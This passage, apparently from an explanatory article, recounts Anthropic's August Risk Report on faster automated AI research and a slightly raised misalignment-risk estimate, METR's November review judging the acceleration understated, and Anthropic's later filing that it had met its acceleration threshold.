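Anthropic published its next *Risk Report* in August. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company reported signs that models were getting faster at automated research. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It still didn't believe its models had reached the threshold of two years' progress in one year. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that the company invited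 METR to check this.

METR's review of the August report's section on automated research is dated 5 November on its *Updates* page, the same day METR published its independent assessment of Anthropic. METR said that the August report had understated the acceleration. The assessment estimated that progress had roughly doubled, and Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, took it to show that Anthropic had probably already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

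All 15 respondents in February may have been right that Opus 4.6 couldn't take over an entry-level job. But the speedup METR found came mostly from AI assisting people who still had their jobs, which asking about replacement could not have revealed.
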